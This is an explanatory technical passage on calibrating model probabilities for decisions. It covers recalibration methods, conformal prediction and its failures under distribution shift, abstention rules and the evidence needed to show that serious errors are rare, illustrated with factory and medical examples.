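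Being able to hold a batch for testing changes which errors in the probability matter. Testing was the best option when the probability was between about 2.4% and 44%, so a manager who can test the batch will do so whether the model gives 5% or 15%, and confusing the two does no harm. She now needs accurate probabilities around 2.4% and 44%, where an error can change her decision. If the model gives 2% and the true rate is 6%, she ships the batch at an expected loss of 54, when the expected loss from holding it would have been about 25.

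Van Calster and colleagues describe a case in which calibration mattered more than discrimination. A study of 2 million British patients compared two models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Their AUROCs were almost the same, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the traditional 20% threshold for treatment, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would therefore have led to overtreatment.

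Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this point in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. Assuming that the true risk rises with the score, they show that among all versions of a model that rank cases in the same order, a version has the highest possible net benefit if and only if it is calibrated at the decision threshold. Errors at other probabilities do not affect that decision unless they move a case across the threshold.

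### What small samples and wide bins hide

Binning itself introduces errors. Suppose a bin holds 10 batches, each correctly given a 10% chance of being bad. The bin will contain no bad batches about 35% of the time, one 39% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. The gap between the predicted and observed rates averages 0.07, even though the model is exactly right. Gaps in different bins cannot cancel out because the ECE uses absolute values. With 1,000 batches in the bin, the average gap falls below 0.01.

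Wider bins contain more cases but can hide errors. If a bin contains 50 batches predicted at 2% with a true rate of 8%, and 50 predicted at 8% with a true rate of 2%, the average prediction and the expected observed rate are both 5%, so the bin looks perfect even though the model has ranked the two groups backwards. Simeone notes that no choice of bins can both average away the noise and keep enough detail to locate the errors. He recommends sorting the cases by predicted probability and plotting the running total of the differences between predictions and outcomes, which needs no bins.

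The measures can also disagree. In 2026, *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compared four models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. The hierarchical model had the second-best Brier score (0.141) but the worst ECE (0.118), and its slope of 2.69 meant its predictions were far too moderate. The 95% interval for its ECE (0.096 to 0.183) overlapped with the best model's (0.059 to 0.142). All four ECE estimates lie in the lower half of their intervals. Upward bias in ECE would produce this pattern if the intervals came from resampling the test data, because resampling adds noise.

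Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, describe the difficulty as a conflict between testability and actionability. A measure is testable if analysts can estimate it from a finite sample, and actionable if a low value guarantees good decisions. The ECE is actionable, as the limit of 5 per batch illustrates, but in many practical cases it is not testable. They propose a measure that compares predictions with outcomes over intervals of predicted probability, and show that it is both testable and actionable. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) claims the same for a different measure, rankECE.

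A plant with a known threshold can more simply check the cases on either side of it. Suppose 400 past batches had predictions between 5% and 10%, with an average of 7.5%. If the model is right, the observed rate should fall within about 2.6 percentage points of that average 95% of the time. With this many batches, the plant could detect a true rate of 15%, but probably not one of 9%.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. A chip factory where 1% of lots are defective would need about 20,000 lots to find 200 defective ones. With less data, they consider it defensible to check only the calibration slope and intercept. They advise against the commonly used Hosmer–Lemeshow test because it has little power to detect miscalibration and does not show its type or size.

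Data are scarcest at extreme probabilities, where some irreversible decisions have their thresholds. If 100 predictions of 99% all come true, the true rate could still be 97%, because a rate of 97% would produce that result about 5% of the time. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* reports that the model was well calibrated up to a risk of about 17%, but that a predicted 30% corresponded to an observed rate of around 20%. About 92% of the patients had predictions below 17.5%, so the researchers had few cases for checking higher predictions. The error probably matters little in this case, since patients above 17.5% would count as very high risk anyway, but it would matter a great deal to someone with a threshold of 25%.

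### Why neural networks became overconfident

In 2005 researchers found that neural networks, which learn by adjusting layers of simple calculations, typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on problems with two outcomes. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that newer networks did not. When networks sorted images into 100 categories, the ECE for confidence in the top choice was 4.85% for an old 5-layer network and 16.53% for a 110-layer one. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

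Guo and colleagues suggest an explanation but do not claim to have proved it. Training reduces a loss, which is higher when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by moving the network's probabilities closer to 100%. In one of their training runs, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

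*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) still describes overconfidence in neural networks as a widely reported problem, but it cites theoretical work in which calibration does not simply worsen as models get larger. A plant therefore can't tell from a network's size or age whether its probabilities are right, and has to check them on its own data.

### Correcting the probabilities

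Recalibration adds a small function that corrects a trained model's predictions without changing the model itself. The developers run the model on held-out cases, which were not used in training, and record each prediction with its outcome. They fit the function to these pairs, then check the result on a third set of cases, because a fair test of recalibration needs fresh data, as it does for a decision curve.

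**Platt scaling** fits a line to the log-odds. If z is the log-odds of the original prediction, the new log-odds are az + b. Suppose that, among held-out batches, 15% of those given a 5% chance of being bad were bad, as were 40% of those given a 60% chance. Setting a to 0.40 and b to −0.57 corrects both predictions and changes a prediction of 20% to about 25%. Because the method fits only two numbers, it needs fairly little data. In one of Mishra and colleagues' simulations, a model overestimated every risk. Recalibrating it this way on 500 cases raised its net benefit from 28.2% to 41.7% of what a perfect model would achieve, and using 10,000 cases raised it only to 42.2%.

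**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single number T, the temperature. For two outcomes, it is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. Setting T to 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), 10% becomes 25%, and 50% stays the same. With two outcomes, the method leaves the ranking of cases and the AUROC unchanged, but it can improve decisions because it changes which cases are above a 10% threshold.

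Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method applying a linear formula to the log-probabilities that never changes which outcome a model ranks as most likely. This preserves the model's accuracy but limits what the method can correct. For example, it cannot turn a 60% prediction into 40%, as Platt scaling did for the batches.

Fitting a single parameter, the temperature, takes the least data, but a small sample can still give a misleading value. If the model classifies every held-out case correctly, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every prediction into 0% or 100%. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can happen just because the sample is too small, and suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 so that recalibration can never make a model more confident.

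**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher prediction should never mean a lower risk. It arranges the held-out cases in order of prediction and merges neighbouring groups whose observed rates are in the wrong order. Suppose there are 100 batches at each of four predictions:

| Original prediction | Bad batches out of 100 | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 3% |
| 5% | 12 | 10% |
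| 8% | 8 | 10% |
| 20% | 25 | 25% |

The batches predicted at 5% were bad more often than those predicted at 8%, so the method combines them into one group with 20 bad batches out of 200, or 10%. The method can correct errors of almost any shape, but it creates ties, and it needs more data because each group's rate depends only on its own cases. If the 40 batches with the highest predictions all happened to be bad, the corrected prediction would be 100%. A plant should not scrap anything because of that prediction, since the true rate could be as low as 93%.

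Guo and colleagues compared the methods on the 110-layer network with 5,000 held-out images. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, and isotonic regression cut it to 4.99%. Matrix scaling, a version of Platt scaling with about 10,000 parameters for 100 categories, raised the ECE to 25.49% because it fitted the noise in the held-out images. On a two-outcome task with 872 held-out sentences, isotonic regression reached 1.65%, slightly better than the 1.84% from temperature scaling. Simple methods are safer when data are limited, but no single method is always best.

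Developers can also focus recalibration on predictions near the decision threshold. Mishra and colleagues simulated a model that underestimated risk near a 30% threshold and overestimated it elsewhere. With 5,000 cases, ordinary recalibration raised the net benefit from 0.430 to 0.455, and giving more weight to cases near the threshold raised it to 0.503. With 500 cases, the weighting made no difference.

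They then tried the method on real data from 538 Black men. The average predicted ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 12.5%, but only 7.1% of the men developed it. The treatment threshold was 7.5%. Weighting raised the estimated net benefit from 0.179 to 0.304, but the 95% interval for the higher figure ran from 0.02 to 0.59, so the improvement is uncertain. Mishra and colleagues also advise looking for the cause of miscalibration before correcting it, because a problem such as a faulty sensor is better fixed by repair than by recalibration.

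### Language models that give a probability and then choose

A language model can give a probability and recommend an action in the same answer. Mattei and Loureiro, citing Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), report that such models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on large amounts of text. Further training with rewards makes their calibration worse, and so does chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

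Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether a model's actions follow from the probabilities it states. They used six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, because organisations that have to keep their data on site often cannot use the largest ones. Each model read written cases from 20 datasets, on subjects such as medicine and equipment failure, and estimated the probability of an event five times for each case. In a new conversation, it received the same evidence along with the costs of the two possible errors, gave a probability again, and chose ACT or HOLD, where HOLD meant not acting rather than postponing the action. In one case, unnecessary support for a student cost 100 and a missed dropout cost 1,000, so the model should have chosen ACT if it put the probability of dropout above 9.1%.

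When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they stated in the same answer, compared with half for a coin toss. Larger models did hardly better. Chain-of-thought reasoning, which may harm calibration, reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the models.

The model's probabilities changed when the prompt included the costs, although the evidence was the same. After allowing for random variation, direct answers shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points, more than the gap between 5% and 15% in the batch example. A plant that checks calibration using prompts without the costs therefore learns little about the probabilities the model will give when the costs are included. It would be safer to ask the model only for a probability, always in the same wording, recalibrate that number on past outcomes, and let ordinary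 software compare it with the threshold.

The experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, so a model that answered 50% every time and chose accordingly would have passed. The results also may not apply to the largest models, which Yamin and colleagues describe as imperfect but fairly coherent, based on earlier studies.

Extra training on worked examples reduced these contradictions. Three of the models, using chain-of-thought reasoning, then contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs appeared in a familiar form. Models trained to answer directly still did so in 16% to 43% of cases when the costs appeared in a kind of form absent from their training.

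Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text in half the cases. A threshold requires both costs, so the right response was to name what was missing and make no choice. When they answered directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, in 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%.

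## What do uncertainty estimates guarantee?

Calibration describes groups of predictions, but an engineer about to replace one bearing wants to know how wrong the prediction for that bearing might be. An uncertainty estimate is meant to express this as a number, an interval or a list of possible outcomes. For example, a model might predict that the bearing will last another 40 days, with a 95% interval of 27 to 53 days. Of every 100 such intervals, 95 should contain the true figure.

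### How models produce an interval

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train a model several times with slight differences and measure how much its predictions vary. A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each network predicts an outcome and a variance, which measures how noisy that outcome is. The ensemble's total variance is the average of these noise variances plus the variance of the predicted outcomes across the networks, which reflects lack of knowledge.

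Suppose the five networks predict 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 days, each with a noise variance of 36. The predictions have a variance of 8, so the total is 44. Its square root is 6.6, and 1.96 times that gives an interval of 40 ± 13 days. For a bearing from a new manufacturer, the networks might predict 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 days. The average is still 40, but the interval is now 10 to 70. (Chip makers compare two different models in a similar way and call the result a reliance index.)

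Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one part. If the developers leave dropout on after training and run the same case 100 times, they get 100 slightly different predictions. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each of its weights instead of a single value, and developers draw 100 versions of the network from those distributions. The exact Bayesian calculation usually takes too much computation, so in practice both methods approximate it.

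These methods detect an unfamiliar case only if the versions disagree about it. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) point out in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that the networks in an ensemble may also agree outside their training data, in which case the interval stays narrow.

A Gaussian process instead bases the width of its interval on distance from the training data. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outcomes, so the interval is narrow near past cases and widens further away, up to a default width. A formula called the kernel determines how fast it widens, and past data cannot show which kernel is right where there are no data. Lawal and colleagues tested this on a ship's gas turbine at speeds above the training range. With one kernel, the intervals contained every true value but were twice as wide as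 the whole range of possible outcomes. With the kernels that did best on the training data, the intervals contained 80% of the true values.

### Split conformal prediction

All these intervals depend on the model's assumptions. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee that holds for any model, good or bad. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For bearings and a 10% error rate, it works like this:

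1. Set aside 199 past bearings and train the model on the others.
2. Predict the life of each of the 199 and record how many days each prediction is off.
3. Sort the 199 errors from smallest to largest and take the 180th. Suppose it is 12 days.
4. For each new bearing, report the prediction plus or minus 12 days.

The 180 comes from the formula (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the error rate and n is the number of calibration cases, which gives here 0.9 × 200 = 180. The new bearing's error will be the 200th. If nothing distinguishes the new bearing from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the order, so the chance that it is among the 180 smallest is 180 in 200, or 90%. A poor model has larger errors and therefore wider intervals, but the chance is still 90%.

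The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the plant is equally likely to see the same 200 observations, from the 199 bearings and the new one, in any order. This is true of independent draws from a process that never changes, but generally not of bearings from before and after a change of supplier.

A low error rate requires many calibration cases. With fewer than 9 cases for a 90% interval, or fewer than 999 for a 99.9% interval, the formula gives a rank larger than the number of errors in the list, and the interval becomes infinite. The 90% is an average over the sets of 199 bearings that the plant might have drawn. The actual rate for any one set will usually be between 86% and 94%. A plant that wants to be 95% sure of reaching 90% should use about the 187th smallest error instead.

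The method also works when the model predicts a category. The error is then 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true category, and the output lists every category whose error would be within the cut-off. Simeone's cautious decision-maker, who picks the action with the least bad worst case, can use this list.

Exchangeability is easy to break by accident. Lawal and colleagues predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines, each with many rows of readings. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, the 95% intervals contained the true value for 96% of readings from new engines, and for 90% in the worst-covered range of remaining life. When they set aside random rows, so that the same engines appeared in training and calibration, these figures fell to 90% and 78%. The model had been trained on those engines, so its errors on the calibration rows were smaller than its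 errors on new engines. The intervals were also narrower, which made the faulty method look better.

### Why the guarantee is only an average

Suppose 90% of a factory's output is a common product and 10% is a rare one. If the intervals contain the true value for every common item and for none of the rare ones, the overall rate is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%, so the guarantee holds. Barber and colleagues give a medical example in which a doctor's forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

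Rare outcomes cause the same problem. If 1% of lots are defective, a program that lists only "sound" for every lot satisfies a 95% guarantee but never finds a defective one. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that conformal lists do not guarantee the chosen rate for each class of image, so a change in how common the classes are can also break the overall guarantee.

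No useful method can guarantee the 90% for every individual case without further assumptions. Suppose a plant measures furnace temperature so precisely that no two batches have the same value, and a new batch comes out at 351.27 degrees. In principle, the process could behave differently at that temperature than at 351.26 or 351.28. To guarantee 90% at exactly 351.27, however the process behaves, a method would need an interval wide enough to include almost any outcome. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that such intervals have infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for methods that try to estimate only the average or median outcome at a given input.

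Engineers usually know more than the theorem assumes, for example that the outcome changes smoothly with temperature. Batches at similar temperatures then provide evidence about each other, and with enough data the rate for individual cases can come close to 90%. But this guarantee depends on the outcome actually changing smoothly.

Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. One crude method is to use 99.5% intervals for everyone. If only 0.5% of all cases are misses, a group containing a tenth of the cases cannot have a miss rate above 5%. With 199 calibration cases, this means using the largest of their errors. They prove that no method can do much better, so even this weaker guarantee requires much wider intervals.

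### Guarantees for groups, losses and sequences

A factory can calibrate separately for each group it knows in advance to matter, but this does not protect groups that nobody thought of. To get 199 calibration cases for a product that makes up a tenth of output, the factory needs about 2,000 cases in total. Calibrating on defective lots alone takes many more, because they are rare.

Conformal risk control, which Lawal and colleagues review, limits an average loss instead of the number of misses. Suppose a model marks the areas of a wafer that score above a cut-off for suspicion, and the loss is the share of real defects outside the marked areas. With a lower cut-off, the model marks more of the wafer and never misses more defects. To keep the average loss for new wafers at 5% or less, the factory runs the model on 199 past wafers and picks the highest cut-off for which the losses add up to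 no more than 9. This limit is 0.05 × 200 = 10, minus 1 in case the model misses every defect on the new wafer. The model can still miss every defect on one wafer in 20.

Successive readings from a machine are usually not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Adaptive conformal methods adjust the intervals as outcomes arrive. With a 10% target, the method might lower its working error rate by 0.9 percentage points after each miss, which widens the next interval, and raise it by 0.1 points after each success. Nine successes then cancel one miss, so over the long run about 10% of the intervals miss, even if the process changes. But the misses can come in a row, and the method needs outcome data, which may be missing when a factory scraps a batch without finding out whether it was bad.

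Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, object that such methods correct themselves only after errors have happened, while some decisions need a reliable bound beforehand. They calibrate on independent samples from a system's long-run steady state, which restores the guarantee for predictions one step ahead. For k steps, the guaranteed rate falls from 1 − α to 1 − kα, and the width grows by a factor of

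(Lᵏ − 1) / (L − 1)

where L measures how strongly the model magnifies an error from one step to the next. Suppose a furnace model is accurate to ±2 degrees one step ahead, with 99% probability. Ten steps ahead, the guarantee is 90%. The interval is ±13 degrees if errors shrink by a tenth at each step (L = 0.9) and ±32 degrees if they grow by a tenth (L = 1.1). Starting from a one-step error rate of 10%, the ten-step guarantee would be zero. None of this applies while the furnace is starting up or after a fault, because it is not then in its steady state.

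### What happens when conditions change

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. They tested each method on cases like those in training, on a mix that leaned towards one end of the training range, and on conditions rare in or absent from the training data. These last conditions included concrete older than any in training, a power plant on its hottest days and engines with a new kind of fault. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value, averaged over the seven datasets.

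| Method | Similar cases | Partly shifted | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 54% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% |

Conformal prediction did badly in new conditions partly because its underlying model used decision trees, which predict a constant value beyond the range of their training data. In one test, the models learned from buildings with windows covering up to 25% of the relevant area, then predicted the heating needs of buildings with 40%. Two tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 units, the same as they predicted for buildings with 25%, but the true average was 25.4. Across the tree-based methods, the intervals contained the true value for only 2% to 4% of these buildings. Calibration could not correct this because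 the developers had measured the errors where the model was accurate.

The deep ensemble's intervals, by contrast, tended to be wider where its errors were larger, but they were not wide enough. Their widths could still be useful for deciding which cases to inspect first.

The comparison does not show which method is safest. The best method varied across the seven datasets, three of which came from simulators, and the researchers found no consistent difference in quality between the methods. Choosing settings that did well on the training data did not help in new conditions.

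### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An alternative is to check whether a case is unfamiliar before using the prediction. A plant can measure how far each new batch is from the nearest training batches and hold any batch that is further away than 99% of ordinary ones. It will also hold 1% of ordinary batches. COMPOSER, a hospital model for sepsis, uses a related check and makes no prediction for unfamiliar patients.

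Weighted conformal prediction builds a check like this into the interval. Developers train a second model to tell old inputs from new ones, and use its output to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. The new case also has a weight, and with a 95% target, the interval becomes infinite if that weight is more than 5% of the total, which amounts to abstention. With 199 calibration cases of weight 1, this happens once the new case's weight exceeds about 10.5.

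In new conditions, this method abstained on 85% of Lawal and colleagues' test cases, and on 98% in the five datasets where the inputs were outside the training range. Abstaining was right because the calibration data contained nothing comparable, but it did not make the method fully safe. For old concrete, the method abstained on 97% of cases, and only 67% of the remaining intervals were correct.

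Weighting can also leave too few useful calibration cases. If 10 cases out of 100 have a weight of 10 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.1, together they are equivalent to about 12 equally weighted cases. In the partly shifted test, the calibration set was equivalent to about 12 cases, and the method abstained on 54% of buildings. It abstained on almost none in the datasets where the calibration set was equivalent to more than 120. Other methods widen the intervals or lists in advance to allow for a shift of a chosen size. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested some of these on corrupted photographs. They were right more often than split conformal prediction, but their lists were longer, and they too got worse as the corruption increased.

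Checks on a model's inputs cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same. Lawal and colleagues studied a cheap air-quality sensor that engineers had calibrated before December and left running through the winter. Almost all the winter readings were within the earlier range, but cold weather and ageing had changed the pollution level that a given reading corresponded to. From December to March, the Gaussian process's 95% intervals contained the true level only 69% to 74% of the time. Engineers could detect this only by comparing the sensor with an accurate instrument.

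The length of a conformal list can also mislead. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, found that in the worst-affected tasks the lists became shorter but contained the truth much less often, so anyone who took a short list as a sign of certainty would have been most reassured when the model was failing. The study suggests checking beforehand whether a model depends heavily on a single input. Such dependence correlated strongly with failure (0.85 across 16 tasks), while generic tests for shift barely correlated with it (0.19 or less). The finding is exploratory and may not extend to neural networks.

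### When should a model abstain?

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the standard rule for abstention. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, c for abstaining and 0 for a correct answer. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it incurs an average penalty of 1 − p, so the model should abstain when 1 − p is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through c = 0.2, where the model answers only if one outcome has a probability above 80%. The decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. With two outcomes and c above 0.5, the model should never abstain.

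If the two errors have different costs, there are two separate limits. In the earlier example of the batch that the manager could hold, she should ship it below about 2.4%, scrap it above about 44% and test it in between.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when they contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and abstentions, and suggests a separate threshold for each class. Recalibration can help, but if it preserves the order of the cases, a model that abstains on the least confident tenth will still abstain on the same cases. Rabanser (2025) argues more generally in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot repair a bad ranking.

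*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain: ambiguity, where similar cases have had different outcomes, and novelty, where the model has seen few or no similar cases. Chow's rule, which abstains when the model's confidence is too low, handles ambiguity. It does not catch a novel case that the model predicts with 99% confidence, so a plant also needs a check for unfamiliar inputs.

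To evaluate abstention, analysts sort the test cases by confidence and calculate the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes. Plotting these error rates against coverage, the share of cases answered, gives the risk–coverage curve. In an invented example with 1,000 batches, an error costs 100 and passing a batch to an inspector costs 10.

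| Share answered | Errors | Errors as a share of answered cases | Errors as a share of all cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 5,500 |
| 80% | 20 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 4,000 |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5,000 |
| 100% | 80 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8,000 |

A supplier who reported only the error rate among answered cases could lower it by having the model abstain more. Total cost is lowest at 80%, because the next 100 batches have an error rate of 20%, above the 10% at which passing them to the inspector is worthwhile. This calculation assumes that the inspector is always right. In *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) tested models for tasks such as failure prediction and found that counting rejected predictions as a cost often changed which model performed best.

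Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this gives too much weight to errors on the most confident predictions. With 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident one adds about 11 times as much to the area as an error on the 500th. They propose dividing the undetected errors by all cases, including rejected ones, which reduces the ratio to about 2. This changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. The new measure omits the cost of rejected cases, so a plant has to add that itself.

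### Confident errors

Abstention works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, found that this was true on clean data but less so as conditions changed. Under the most severe shifts, abstaining on the least confident 10% of images did not improve accuracy, and it lowered accuracy for the most overconfident models. Confident errors made up 9.9% of test images on average.

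Results on medical images are more mixed. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to find a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs in X-rays from one hospital system, then tested them on X-rays from another. Across the four combinations of network and condition, average confidence in wrong answers was 70% to 83%. Recalibrating the networks by temperature scaling on 202 images from the first hospital system raised it in every combination, to 74% to 86%. The networks had been underconfident on those 202 images, so all the fitted temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence. Mattei and Loureiro's suggestion to forbid such temperatures would have prevented the increase.

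A well-calibrated model can still be highly confident in wrong answers. If 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of a collapsed lung and the model correctly gives them 10%, it will answer "no" with 90% confidence and be wrong for about 100 of them. Something like this probably explains part of the result for collapsed lungs, where the calibration error was only 2% to 5%. For fluid around the lungs, the error was 10% to 18%, which is clearer evidence that the probabilities were wrong.

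A model's confidence can still help identify false findings at a new hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested a model from a US hospital at two hospitals in Hanoi, where 56.6% of its positive findings were false. Among the half with the highest confidence, 42.1% were false. They also tested heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the model, on the theory that a wrong finding would have an implausible heatmap. Among the half with the most plausible heatmaps, 50.3% were false, and combining heatmap plausibility with confidence was almost no better than using confidence alone at any hospital.

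### Can low uncertainty guarantee high accuracy?

The National Academies propose, as a research goal, that a model should estimate its uncertainty for each input, so that low uncertainty guarantees high accuracy and high uncertainty triggers a safeguard. They note that a leading image classifier is 97% accurate, while safety-critical systems commonly require an error rate of one in a billion. They say that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

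The impossibility theorem does not rule out the proposal, because the theorem concerns guarantees for every individual input. The cases with low reported uncertainty form a single group, whose error rate a plant can measure. The guarantee would still be an average over that group, so the error rate for a rare product within it could be much higher.

The uncertainty estimate would also have to separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A 3% error rate means 30 million errors in a billion images. If the classifier abstained on 10% of the images, those would have to include all but about one of the errors. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the model's confidence distinguished true findings from false ones with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69. The estimate can be less discriminating if the system has other protection, and the National Academies suggest adding sensors that work when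 a camera fails.

The conditions in use would have to match those in which the developers measured the error rate, or the system would have to detect the difference. The National Academies acknowledge that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs assume the training data vary in all the ways that new cases will, which nobody can check before deployment. The winter sensor shows that even inputs within the training range can be misleading. The estimate must also be free from deliberate manipulation, since Rabanser shows that someone can alter uncertainty signals to hide errors while the model's accuracy stays high.

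These conditions are most plausible for a narrow, stable process with many past cases and outcomes that people continue to check. Even there, high uncertainty is a better reason to hold a batch than low uncertainty is to scrap one. If the estimate is too high, the plant pays for an unnecessary inspection, but if it is too low, the plant may destroy a good batch without inspecting it.

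## How much testing shows that serious errors are rare?

Suppose a chip factory tests its model on 3,000 sound lots, and the model marks none of them for scrapping. Its error rate on sound lots may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That is 74% for a rate of 1 in 10,000, 5% for 1 in 1,000 and 0.2% for 1 in 500. The factory can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it has little evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

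### The rule of three

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which n clean trials in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if no errors occur in n independent trials, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without a complication. A surgeon who has operated 50 times without cutting a bile duct can rule out only rates above about 6%.

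One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the factory would need 4,700 trials to claim 1 in 1,000. A model's true error rate must be much lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the model will get through 3,000 trials without an error only 22% of the time.

Only cases in which the serious error could happen count as trials. To show that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 defective lots, the factory must test it on 3,000 defective lots, which means collecting about 300,000 lots at a base rate of 1%. Testing 3,000 sound lots can show that the model flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 sound lots, but that false-alarm rate gives a PPV of only about 90%, as in the earlier example. To show that at most 1 in 1,000 scrapped lots is sound, the factory must inspect 3,000 lots that the model would have scrapped and find that all of them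 are defective.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that people who use an upper bound in place of a best estimate, in order to be cautious, may make worse decisions. If a new supplier has delivered 25 batches, all good, the upper bound on the share of bad batches is 11%. A manager with a 10% threshold who treated that bound as the probability would scrap the next batch. If she started out thinking every rate equally likely, the probability that the next batch is bad is 1/27, or 3.7%. Shipping it then has an expected loss of 33, and scrapping it 96. Drug companies also use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody had in the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the result can make such a side effect look more common than it is.

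### Failure rates that testing cannot show

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours on average. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of more than a million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one.

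Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. If someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand clean hours give even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion more take a billion clean hours.

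Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because tests tend to expose the frequent faults first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units during testing, while the total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. A repair may also add a new fault. Retraining a machine-learning model is riskier in this respect because it can change the prediction for any case. Failure-free trials of the old version are therefore weak evidence about the new one.

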